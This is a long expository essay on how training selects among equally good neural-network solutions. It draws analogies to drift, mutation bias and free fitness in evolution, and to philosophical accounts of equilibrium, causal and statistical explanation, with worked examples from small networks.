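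This procedure produces neutral drift. In the two-weight network, mutations keep changing w1 − w2 at random even after the network fits its example. If each mutation changes each weight by about 0.01 and the rule accepts nearly all mutations, the difference typically moves by about 1.4 over 10,000 steps. But this drift comes from noise that is equally strong in every direction and, unlike mini-batch noise, does not vanish at a perfect fit. The equivalence therefore supports the comparison with evolution while the loss is falling, but not when training moves among equally good solutions.

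### Biased mutation

Mutation bias, like drift, is a non-adaptive process in evolution. When a difference in fitness is too small to matter, the odds in Kim's formula reduce to m, the ratio of the two mutation rates, so the variant that mutation produces more often predominates. Manrubia and colleagues note that particular mutations are especially common in stretches of DNA where C is followed by G, and they cite experiments in which such biases influenced how proteins adapted.

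Mutation bias models the effect of how a programmer writes the weights better than drift does. Suppose that in Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, mutations of w1 are typically twice as large as those of w2. Each weight's average speed is proportional to its slope times the square of its typical mutation size, so w1 moves four times as fast as w2. Starting from (0, 0), the average run ends at (1.6, 0.4). Gradient descent ends at the same function, 1.6x1 + 0.4x2, when the programmer writes the first weight as 2u. In both cases, the solutions fit equally well, and the procedure makes one kind of change more readily than another.

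This is also a better kind of explanation than drift, because it favors one solution over another before the run begins. Someone who knows the relative sizes of the mutations can predict the average endpoint and change the endpoint by changing those sizes.

### Survival of the flattest

The preference for flat solutions under label noise seems to have a counterpart in biology. When mutations are frequent, a variant that reproduces more slowly can outcompete a faster one if its offspring tolerate mutations better. Claus Wilke and colleagues called this the survival of the flattest in 2001. Suppose one variant has ten offspring, 50% of which are unharmed by mutations, and another has eight, 90% of which are unharmed. The first leaves an average of 5 healthy offspring and the second 7.2. If mutations became so rare that nearly all offspring were unharmed, the first would leave more.

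This effect depends on having a population. In a simple example from Manrubia and colleagues, a genotype has 100 sites and survives if at most 10 of them have changed, and all survivors are equally fit. Most viable genotypes have exactly 10 changes, because there are more ways to choose 10 sites than fewer. A population that moves like a single walker spends most of its time at this limit, where 90% of mutations are fatal, so on average only about 20% of its mutations are harmless. In a large population with frequent mutations, lineages farther from the limit lose fewer offspring, and the average rises to about 60%.

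A single network in training leaves no offspring, so it resembles the walker. In the abx example, it moves toward flatter solutions because of how label noise combines with the slopes of the output. Survival of the flattest predicts this direction correctly but wrongly attributes it to competition between lineages. The mechanism matters in practice because label noise leaves w1 − w2 unchanged in the two-weight network. Competition between lineages isn't needed to explain that case either.

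### Free fitness

A single walker can still favor some traits over others, because different numbers of genotypes produce them. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, express the balance between selection and drift as a quantity called free fitness, which Yoh Iwasa had introduced in 1988. In the form that Manrubia and colleagues give for rare mutations, it is

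free fitness = F + (ln Ω)/(2Nₑ)

where F is the fitness of a trait and Ω is the number of genotypes that produce it. The long-run probability of the trait is proportional to e^(2Nₑ × free fitness), which equals Ω × e^(2NₑF).

Suppose a million genotypes produce trait A and 1,000 produce trait B, but B has a fitness advantage of 0.001. With an effective population size of 1,000, A is about 135 times as likely as B. With a size of 10,000, B is about 485,000 times as likely as A. If the two traits are equally fit, A is 1,000 times as likely as B at any population size.

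This has the same form as the free energy in singular learning theory, with loss replacing fitness, volume replacing the number of genotypes, and the number of training examples replacing 2Nₑ. The match is closest for Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, where β corresponds to 2Nₑ. If the weights stay within a bounded region and the procedure runs long enough, it visits each setting of the weights with a probability proportional to e^(−βL), so of two kinds of solution with equal loss, the one with more volume is more probable.

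It is unclear what should replace Nₑ in ordinary training. The question is open even in biology. *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021) keeps population size separate from the overall level of randomness, because a changing environment also adds noise. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise depends on the learning rate, the mini-batch size and the current weights, and it can vanish, so no single fixed number measures its strength throughout training.

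### Arrival of the frequent

Free fitness describes the long-run outcome of evolution, which a population may never reach. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) studied how long populations take to find new traits, using the folded shapes of short RNA molecules. The roughly 1.1 trillion possible 20-letter sequences fold into only 11,219 shapes, and some shapes have vastly more sequences than others. Starting from one common shape, simulated populations typically found the most frequent alternatives within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they had still missed more than 42% of the shapes that were one mutation away from some sequence that folds into the starting shape.

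In another simulation, two shapes were both fitter than the starting one, but mutations produced the first about 45 times as often as the second. The first usually took over the population, even when the second was much fitter. A fitter shape cannot spread if it never appears, whatever its long-run probability. Schaper and Louis stress that this effect differs from survival of the flattest and free fitness, which both assume that selection and mutation have had time to reach a balance.

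Guess-and-check stops at the first setting of the weights that fits, so it usually finds the kind of solution that fills the most volume in weight space. Gradient descent also often keeps a solution it reaches early, but volume does not reliably determine which solution that is. In grokking, networks can reach a memorizing solution first even though, according to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, generalizing solutions fill far more of weight space. The order in which gradient descent reaches solutions depends on the starting weights and the slopes along the path, so volume alone is not enough to predict it.

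## Explaining by equilibrium or by causal history

When the outcome of training depends on the path, explaining why a run ended where it did may require the run's full history. The history adds little when almost any path would have led to the same outcome. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, distinguished causal explanations, which describe how an event actually came about, from equilibrium explanations, which show that the event would have come about under any of many possible histories.

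### The sex-ratio argument

Sober's main example is that many species have about as many males as females. Ronald Fisher gave the best-known explanation in 1930, although Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, credits Carl Düsing with an algebraic version from 1884. The argument follows parents, their children and their grandchildren.

Suppose the children are 400 males and 600 females, and together they produce 1,200 grandchildren. Every grandchild has one father and one mother, so the average male has 3 offspring and the average female has 2. A parent with four sons can expect 12 grandchildren, while a parent with four daughters can expect 8. If parents pass on a tendency to have sons, that tendency spreads and males become more common. With 600 males and 400 females, parents of daughters have the advantage. With 500 of each, the average is 2.4 for both sexes, so a parent of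 four can expect 9.6 grandchildren from any mix of sons and daughters, and selection on the mix stops.

A population that starts with 10% males and one that starts with 90% therefore both end up with equal numbers of males and females. We can explain the even ratio without knowing where the population started or which births changed it.

Fisher's own version is about what parents spend on their offspring rather than how many they have. At equilibrium, parents as a whole spend equal amounts on sons and daughters, so

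males / females = cost of a daughter / cost of a son

If a daughter takes two units of resources to raise and a son takes one, the population settles at two males for every female. For example, if 800 males and 400 females have 2,400 offspring, the average male has 3 and the average female has 6. Sons and daughters then both give their parents 3 grandchildren per unit of resources.

The equilibrium explains the sex ratio in the population but not the mix of sons and daughters in any one family. In a large population, the ratio is 1:1 whether every parent has equal numbers of sons and daughters or half the parents have only sons and the other half only daughters. Similarly, in the two-weight network with the loss (w1 + w2 − 2)², the equilibrium explains the sum of the weights but not their difference.

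### Whether equilibrium explanations are causal

Sober concluded that equilibrium explanations are not causal. He reasoned that the sex-ratio argument shows only that one of many possible histories occurred, which may not be enough to identify the cause.

Skow, in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, thinks this standard for causal explanation is too strict. Suppose a window breaks, and only Huey, Dewey and Louie could have thrown a rock at it. Learning that Dewey didn't throw one rules out a possible cause without identifying the actual one, and Skow counts that as a partial causal explanation. By Skow's standard, an equilibrium explanation is causal if it rules out even one possible history.

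Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* replies to Sober that an equilibrium explanation can leave out almost everything about where a system started, but must include some information about the forces that act on it. If the sex-ratio argument left out the advantage of the rarer sex, it would show only that populations somehow end up even, which explains nothing. Pendergraft therefore requires an explanation to provide information about causal factors, but not to trace the actual sequence of causes.

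The philosopher James Woodward counts something as a cause if intervening on it would change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* applies this to the sex ratio. The resources needed to raise each sex count as a cause, because changing them would change the ratio the population settles at.

Skow reports that philosophers now widely reject Sober's claim, but it still has defenders. Suárez and Deulofeu (2019), in *Equilibrium Explanation as Structural Non-Mechanistic Explanations*, use a model of how bacteria persist in human hosts to support Sober against Kuorikoski, who holds that explanations of single events are causal even when they come from equilibrium models.

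Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, gives the most detailed defense. He points out that Fisher's model assumes an infinite population and random mating, so it does not accurately describe the causes in any real population. He also argues that the explanation depends on a tradeoff, since one more son means one fewer daughter, and that a tradeoff does not act on anything. No one could change this tradeoff in a real population while leaving everything else the same. Rice keeps Woodward's idea that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions, but drops the requirement that someone could bring those conditions about.

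Rice's last objection is weak when applied to training, because an engineer can change one setting and leave the rest alone. In the two-weight network with weight decay of strength 0.1, every long run ends with both weights at about 0.95. Doubling the strength lowers both to about 0.91. Weight decay is therefore a cause of the endpoint in Woodward's sense, and we can tell this without knowing the path the weights took.

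The argument about equally good solutions does not depend on whether equilibrium explanations are causal. It requires an explanation that favors P over Q, and showing that a process leads to P from every starting point provides one.

### Attracting points and attracting sets

How much an equilibrium explains depends on which starting states lead to it. An equilibrium is global if the system reaches it from every starting state, apart from a few special ones, and local if only some starting states lead there. Pendergraft takes this distinction from Sober. The more local an equilibrium is, the more an explanation has to include about the starting state.

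For example, suppose a network with a single weight computes w²x1 + wx2, and its only training example maps (1, 0) to 1. Both w = 1 and w = −1 fit perfectly, but on the new input (0, 1) they give 1 and −1. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.05, any start between 0 and 3.3 leads to w = 1, and any start between −3.3 and 0 leads to w = −1. To explain why a run ended at 1, we need to know only that it started between 0 and 3.3, not its exact starting value or the path it took.

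A line of solutions is different because the line as a whole attracts the weights, but no point on it pulls them back from its neighbors. If we move the original two-weight network from (2.5, −0.5) to (2.6, −0.6), gradient descent leaves it there, because the loss is still zero. If we instead move it to (2.6, −0.5), training returns it to the line, but at (2.55, −0.55) rather than the original point. An equilibrium explanation can therefore account for why training ended on the line, but explaining the position on it requires the starting weights.

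What each kind of explanation accounts for can change during a run. With weight decay, the weights get close to the line within a few steps and then move slowly along it toward equal values. The table shows where two runs end at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Training | Start at (3, 0) | Start at (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No weight decay, long run | (2.50, −0.50) | (−0.50, 2.50) |
| Weight decay 0.1, 20 steps | (1.95, −0.05) | (−0.05, 1.95) |
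| Weight decay 0.1, 1,000 steps | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.95) |

After 20 steps, the starting weights still explain most of the difference between the two runs. After 1,000 steps, a second equilibrium explanation has replaced the historical one, and nothing in the final weights shows where either run began. Label noise has a similar effect on the model abx, slowly moving its weights along the perfect fits toward equal size.

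The slow process may leave more than one solution. In the earlier network that computes u1v1x1 + u2v2x2, weight decay fixes the sum of the two products but not how that sum is divided. If the two weights in each pair start out equal, gradient descent preserves the ratio of the products. A run that starts with products of 0.4 and 0.1 ends with 1.52 and 0.38, and a run that starts with 0.1 and 0.4 ends with 0.38 and 1.52. The equilibrium therefore explains only the sum, and the ratio has to be explained by the starting weights.

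An equilibrium explanation also need not be adaptationist. Rice notes that a stable state in biology may not maximize fitness, and the stable swings in the earlier quartic example do not minimize the loss. Weight decay leads to an optimum of the full objective, whereas label noise moves a model among solutions that fit the correct answers equally well. So showing that training ends in the same place from every start does not show that a better fit is the reason.

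### Testing whether history matters

Researchers can test which kind of explanation an outcome needs by changing parts of the training run's history, such as the starting weights, the order of the data, or an early period of training on easier examples. If the outcome stays the same, an equilibrium explanation may be enough. If it changes, the explanation has to include whatever made the difference.

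The right kind of explanation can vary from one feature of a network to another. Fehlauer and colleagues' language models, for example, converged on function words but not on rare tokens, so an equilibrium explanation is more promising for the function words.

Agreement between seeds can also mislead, because the usual random starts cover only a small part of weight space. If someone trains the two-weight network without weight decay from 20 seeds, with starting weights around 0.01, all 20 runs will end very close to (1, 1). That point could seem to attract every start, but a run from (3, 0) would end elsewhere. Varying the initialization scale, as Woodworth and colleagues did, is a stronger test than varying the seed alone.

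Even a thorough test shows only that different histories lead to the same outcome. Pendergraft's standard for a full explanation also requires identifying what drives training to that outcome.

When the outcome varies between runs, branching experiments can help show when training settled it. A researcher trains one network for a while, copies it, and continues training each copy with a different order of examples. If copies made after a certain step always reach the same outcome, but copies made earlier do not, training had settled the outcome by about that step.

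Jonathan Frankle and colleagues used this method in a 2020 paper on linear mode connectivity. They checked whether the error stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two finished copies. For standard image classifiers, it did as long as the copies were made after an early point in training. From that point on, the order of the data no longer determined which connected region of low error a run reached.

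But two networks in the same region can still behave differently on new inputs, so the method does not show when every feature of a network is settled. Some features remain unsettled for a long time. Ginjala and colleagues' speech-recognition runs shared a long pretraining history, as did McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT, but the networks in each study still diverged on unfamiliar inputs.

Differences between finished runs can also be temporary, a problem Naomi Saphra describes in The Gradient. She and her coauthors had found that fine-tuned text classifiers fell into clusters that generalized differently. The runs might have become trapped in different basins, or some might only have been slower and would later join the better cluster. To find out, the researchers examined checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Networks near the center of either cluster became more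 strongly connected to it as training continued, which supports the idea that runs become trapped. But some networks did move to the better cluster, so position in a cluster partway through training did not always predict the outcome.

Early events in training can also matter. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra recalls training networks on informal text from social media. An obvious approach was to start with more structured text, such as *The Wall Street Journal*, but she says that an easy task early in training can leave a larger model stuck with simple solutions. She also says that early events expected to matter sometimes turn out not to. Their importance therefore has to be tested case by case.

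### Studying development or the finished network

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that most researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, ask how a model works, whereas she asks why it works that way. For example, a researcher might find that increasing one neuron's activity makes a model produce more French. This finding describes part of the mechanism but doesn't explain why training produced it.

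She argues for studying development partly because a feature's present role can be misleading. A feature may have helped early in training and then lost its function, like the human tailbone. It may also depend on something the network learned earlier, as a complex eye depends on an earlier ability to sense light. In both cases, the final weights alone may not reveal this history.

A model's development during training can also provide evidence about the mechanism behind an ability. If a structure is responsible for the ability, we might expect the two to appear at about the same time. Saphra describes a language model in which an internal structure developed just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar. The timing supports a causal link but does not prove it, because a third change could have produced both. In The Gradient, she grants that causal claims require interventions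 as well as observations of training.

The best case for studying only the finished network is that its weights determine its behavior. If two training runs produced networks with the same weights, the networks would give the same output on every input, however different their histories. Under plain gradient descent, they would also respond identically to the same further training. Someone who fully understood the weights could therefore predict what the network would do without knowing how it developed. Saphra accepts that researchers can establish some simpler claims from the finished network alone, such as which neurons respond to a particular property of the input.

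There is a practical reason too. Developers of proprietary models rarely release checkpoints, and researchers can seldom compare several runs of a large model. For many of the most widely used systems, outsiders may have only the finished network to study, if they can access its weights at all.

These points support studying the finished network to learn how it works, but they do not explain why training selected that solution rather than another equally good one. An equilibrium explanation can make the details of a run's history unnecessary, but establishing one requires a theory of the training process or a comparison with other runs.

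Experiments on image classifiers show how a comparison can change an explanation. Some neurons respond strongly only to one class of images, such as cats. According to Saphra, preventing such neurons from forming during training improves performance, so the network does not need them to classify well, even though their selectivity might suggest that it does. Preventing them from forming lets the rest of the network develop differently, which provides an intact network for comparison. Removing a neuron from a finished network does not.

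## What a good non-adaptive explanation must contain

Suppose an engineer trains 100 networks that differ only in their random seeds. All reach the same training loss, but 30 learn rule A and 70 learn rule B. We can ask why about 30% of runs end with A, or why one particular run did. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, similarly distinguish explaining why networks in general succeed from explaining why a particular network classifies as it does.

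### Outcomes that were not certain

Philosophers disagree about whether a probability can explain a single outcome. Carl Hempel thought that an explanation shows why we should have expected an event, so a statistical law explains only outcomes that it makes highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Jones, who takes penicillin for a streptococcus infection and recovers. On Hempel's view, the drug explains his recovery if most patients who take it recover, but not if fewer than half do. By this standard, nothing about the training procedure could explain why any of the 30 runs learned A.

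Salmon (1971) replaced high probability with statistical relevance. Papineau (1985) describes this as the view that one event explains another if it makes the other more probable. If a smaller initialization scale raised the share of A runs from 5% to 30%, the scale would help explain an A run, even though most runs at that scale would still learn B. Railton (1978) proposed deriving an event's chance from the mechanism behind it, then adding that the event occurred.

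Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, argues that all these accounts go too far. In his view, a theory of radioactive decay explains why an atom has a certain chance of decaying within an hour, but not why it decayed. His test is whether the outcome would have been different if the cited factor had been different. If the atom's chance of decaying had been lower, it might still have decayed, so the decay does not depend on the chance in the way an explanation requires.

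Woodward argues that even a near-certain generalization does not explain its instances. When someone asks why an ice cube is melting in warm water, the answer that such cubes almost always melt invites Woodward's question, "Why doesn't this just generalize my puzzlement?" The same objection applies to the one-layer parentheses networks trained with weight decay. All of them learned to count, but that does not explain why any of them did.

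Woodward accepts that a cause can explain an outcome without making it likely. Even if only a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, nobody develops it without syphilis, so syphilis explains each case. Syphilis does not explain why another patient who had it did not develop paresis, although that outcome was more likely.

We do not have to settle the whole dispute to judge the 100 runs. The training procedure explains why A has a 30% chance, but not why a particular run learned A rather than B. As an explanation of that, it fails Woodward's test, and it fails Sober's because A was the less probable outcome. The training loss also fails both tests, since it is the same for A and B.

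### Why this seed?

A training run's outcome has a further explanation, which an atom's decay may lack. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) made most of the training runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* reproducible bit for bit. In such a system, the chance of learning A is either 0 or 1 given the seed, and the 30% is the share of seeds that lead to A. Salmon's model does not strictly apply here because it requires real indeterminism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Scientific Explanation*).

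Woodward discusses a similar case in genetics. If two brown-eyed parents each carry one copy of the variant for blue eyes, their child has a 25% chance of blue eyes. If the child does have blue eyes, we know that both parents passed on the variant. Blue eyes follow from inheriting two copies, so the explanation is that inheritance rather than the 25% chance.

"Because the seed was 17" is a similar answer, since another seed might have led to B. But it is a poor one because it does not identify what mattered about the starting weights, so it does not help predict which solution training will reach from seed 18.

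In the two-weight network that computes w1x1 + w2x2, the difference between the starting weights explains the result much better. Suppose the starting weights are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. About 24% of runs will output more than 1.5 on the new input (1, 0), because this happens whenever w1 starts more than 1 above w2. A run that starts at (1.3, −0.5) ends at (1.9, 0.1) and outputs 1.9. The seed affected the endpoint only through the starting difference of 1.8, so a run from (2.8, 1.0) would have ended at the same point.

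The single run and the share of runs therefore have different explanations, although both use the same mechanism. The starting difference explains the single run. The spread of the starting weights explains the 24% share, and halving that spread would reduce the share to 8%.

A large network may not have such a summary. Danovski and colleagues' training runs, for example, could diverge even when their starting weights were almost identical. If the rule a network learns is equally sensitive to its starting weights, a short explanation could give only the share of runs that learn each rule. The only explanation of why a particular seed led to a particular rule may be the full training computation.

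### Four requirements

A good answer to why training produced P rather than Q should do four things:

1. Name P and Q, and specify whether the question is about one run or the share of runs.
2. Cite a factor that differed between the runs or that shifts the odds toward P.
3. Give the steps by which that factor affects training.
4. Predict what happens when someone changes the factor and leaves everything else alone.

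An explanation must name the alternative because the relevant factors depend on it. The labels explain why a network learned nesting rather than a rule that fits the training strings badly, but not why it learned nesting rather than counting. The requirement that some factor favor P comes from Lipton's difference condition, with Sober's correction for common causes.

The need for a prediction comes from Woodward's test. His model case is a particle that meets a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Quantum mechanics gives a formula for the chance that the particle gets through, which shows how this chance would change if the barrier were higher or the particle faster. Similarly, Woodworth and colleagues' function Q predicts how the learned function changes with the initialization scale.

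A good non-adaptive explanation must show that a factor changes the odds of the outcome, not just that the outcome *might* have been different without it. Woodward imagines an atom that decays in Los Angeles on a sunny day in Shanghai. If Shanghai had been cloudy, the atom might not have decayed, but the weather there has nothing to do with the decay. Similarly, almost any change to a sensitive training run might change the result. To show that a factor shifts the odds, an engineer has to compare many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the outcome's probability from 30% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer needs about 360 runs at each setting.

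The need for a mechanism is more debatable. Woodward's test does not require one, and an experiment that changes a single factor can establish a cause without one. But without a mechanism, we do not know how far the result extends. For example, someone who knew only how weight decay affected the one-layer parentheses networks would have made the wrong prediction for the two-layer ones.

An explanation that relies on a pattern across very different systems must also give the mechanism behind the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* calls such an explanation incomplete until we know how the pattern comes to hold in all those systems. For instance, the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, helps explain why large learning rates lead to flatter solutions in many kinds of network.

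### What "simplicity bias" leaves out

The explanation "The network learned this rule because of simplicity bias" usually fails several of these requirements. It doesn't predict whether the network will learn counting or nesting, because one could call either rule simpler after seeing the result. Counting could be called simpler because only the final totals matter, and nesting because a program can reject a string at the first unmatched closing parenthesis.

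In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recommend explanations that are "hard to vary", meaning that small edits either worsen the fit to the data or improve it too little to make up for the added complexity. An appeal to simplicity is easy to vary until someone specifies how to measure simplicity. That measure depends on how the programmer represents the weights, and Sterkenburg and colleagues count that choice as part of the inductive bias that needs a justification.

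Even with a fixed measure of simplicity, the name "simplicity bias" does not identify a factor that anyone can change. Woodward observes that we can change a coin's probability of landing heads only indirectly, for example by changing how its mass is distributed. Simplicity bias is also a matter of probabilities, those of different functions, so researchers have to change whatever those probabilities depend on.

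Mingard and colleagues' version of the explanation is much better because they fixed a measure, changed the spread of the random weights, and predicted how complex the trained networks would be. They did not trace how gradient descent reached the functions those networks compute, so their account of the mechanism is still incomplete.

### Structure in the data

Even a complete account of why training tends to select simple functions would not explain why those functions do well on new inputs. Batterman and Woodward accept that stochastic gradient descent probably tends to select functions with a low norm, but argue that this tendency works for photographs because of how photographs are structured. Brightness usually changes little within an object and jumps at its edges. Low-norm functions suit this pattern because they are mostly smooth.

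They draw on Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek's measurements of photographs of woods in New Jersey. The strength of the brightness variations in these images falls with their spatial frequency k roughly as 1/k^(2−η), where η is 0.19, and the statistics look the same at different magnifications. The pattern is robust, since η changed only to 0.20 when Ruderman converted the images to pure black and white.

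Batterman and Woodward argue that the same network, with the same preference for low-norm functions, generalizes from real labels but not from random ones, so the difference must come from the data. This is their reply to the objection that the preference only makes the network's effective model class smaller, and that the explanation is therefore still about the network.

Their account also predicts that networks should do worse on data without this structure. They cite studies in which methods based on decision trees outperformed networks on tables of data. This is a weak test of their particular explanation, because tables differ from photographs in many ways. Altering the photographs is a cleaner test. Maria Refinetti and colleagues made copies of an image collection that kept only the pixel averages and the correlations between pairs of pixels, then restored more complicated correlations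 step by step. Their results suggest that networks learn the simpler statistics first, though Batterman and Woodward call the evidence somewhat preliminary.

Batterman and Woodward compare their approach to the way physicists explain the properties of materials. Suppose a block consists of alternating layers, half of them a conductor with a heat diffusivity of 10 and half an insulator with a diffusivity of 1. For heat that flows along the layers, the effective diffusivity is the ordinary average, 5.5. For heat that flows across them, it is

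1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

The arrangement of the layers makes a threefold difference, while the position of each molecule hardly matters. This fits the view that much of explaining something is showing which details do not matter. In the two-weight network, the starting difference is like the arrangement of the layers because, given that difference, nothing else about the starting weights affects the final function.

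A good non-adaptive explanation must identify which details are irrelevant to the outcome, show that they are irrelevant by a calculation or by varying them, and give the mechanism that produces the outcome. Here, the mechanism is that each step of gradient descent preserves the difference. Calling the effect of the seed "noise" does not give a mechanism or show that any detail is irrelevant.

### Sharing credit among causes

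The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that when several factors affect an outcome, there is often no answer to how much each contributed. If two people lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot divide the wall between them by counting. Sober developed the point in 1988. We can say how much of a particle's acceleration is due to gravity and how much to an electric force because each would have a definite effect alone and the effects add up, but we cannot divide an outcome this way when its causes interact.

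In the two-weight network, the effects of the two starting weights do add up. A run that starts at (a, b) ends with a first weight of 1 + (a − b)/2, so if a and b vary independently, the variance of that final weight is a quarter of the sum of their variances. If the standard deviation is 2 for a and 1 for b, a accounts for 80% of the variance in the final weight.

Even here, the 80% describes a set of runs, not any single run. If the engineer always starts w2 at zero, b accounts for none of the variance, though changing b in any run would still move the endpoint as much as before. Lewontin made the same objection to using shares of variance to measure how much genes and environment cause a trait.

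Kim and colleagues measured how two sources of randomness affect a language model. They trained a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens and recorded its loss on held-out text. They did this five times varying only the starting weights, five times varying only the data order, and five times varying both.

| What varied | Standard deviation of loss | Variance, compared with varying both |
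|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.0076 | 86% |
| Data order | 0.0072 | 77% |
| Both | 0.0082 | 100% |

If the two effects were independent and additive, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. But the two separate variances add up to 163% of the variance with both, so it would be a mistake to credit the starting weights with 86% of the variation.

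One possible reason is that either change alone is enough to send training down a different path, so making both adds little. Kim and colleagues lean toward this explanation, citing earlier work which found that a small amount of instability produces most of the variation between runs.

However, five runs are too few to establish any of this. If losses follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation behind the measured 0.0082 could easily be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.024. That range includes 0.0105, so the data are compatible with simple addition.

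Which source of randomness matters more can also depend on the effect we measure. Changing the starting weights produced slightly more variation in loss, but changing the data order was more useful for ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models. An ensemble benefits when its models make different mistakes, and models with the same loss can still do that.

### Why a network learned nesting

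We can apply the four requirements to one of Li and colleagues' two-layer networks, trained with the strongest weight decay. The nesting and counting rules both fit the training labels, and we want to know why this network learned nesting rather than counting.

Depth changes how likely training is to select each solution. With weight decay this strong, every two-layer network learned nesting and every one-layer network learned to count, so the explanation predicts that the same network with one layer would have learned to count. It does not need to mention the seed, because every seed tried gave the same result.

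One candidate for the missing mechanism is that two-layer networks can carry out the nesting rule with smaller weights than the counting rule, while one-layer networks cannot. Weight decay would then favor different rules at these two depths. To test this, researchers could train networks of each depth to follow each rule, then compare the smallest weights that reach a given training loss. The account would also have to explain why weight decay favored counting again in three-layer networks. If it passed these tests, the training loss and weight decay together would explain the choice, but the training loss alone still would not. The local learning coefficient is another candidate, since Wang and Murfet used it to choose extra training strings that shifted which rule networks learned.

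A three-layer network that learned nesting needs a different explanation, because networks of that depth varied widely. Depth and weight decay can explain what share of such networks learn nesting, but an explanation of a single network may also need to include its starting weights and the order of its training data. Li and colleagues' runs let us check whether the network still learns nesting when only the order changes. If it doesn't, the starting weights explain the result only in combination with the order, and there may be no answer to how much each contributed.
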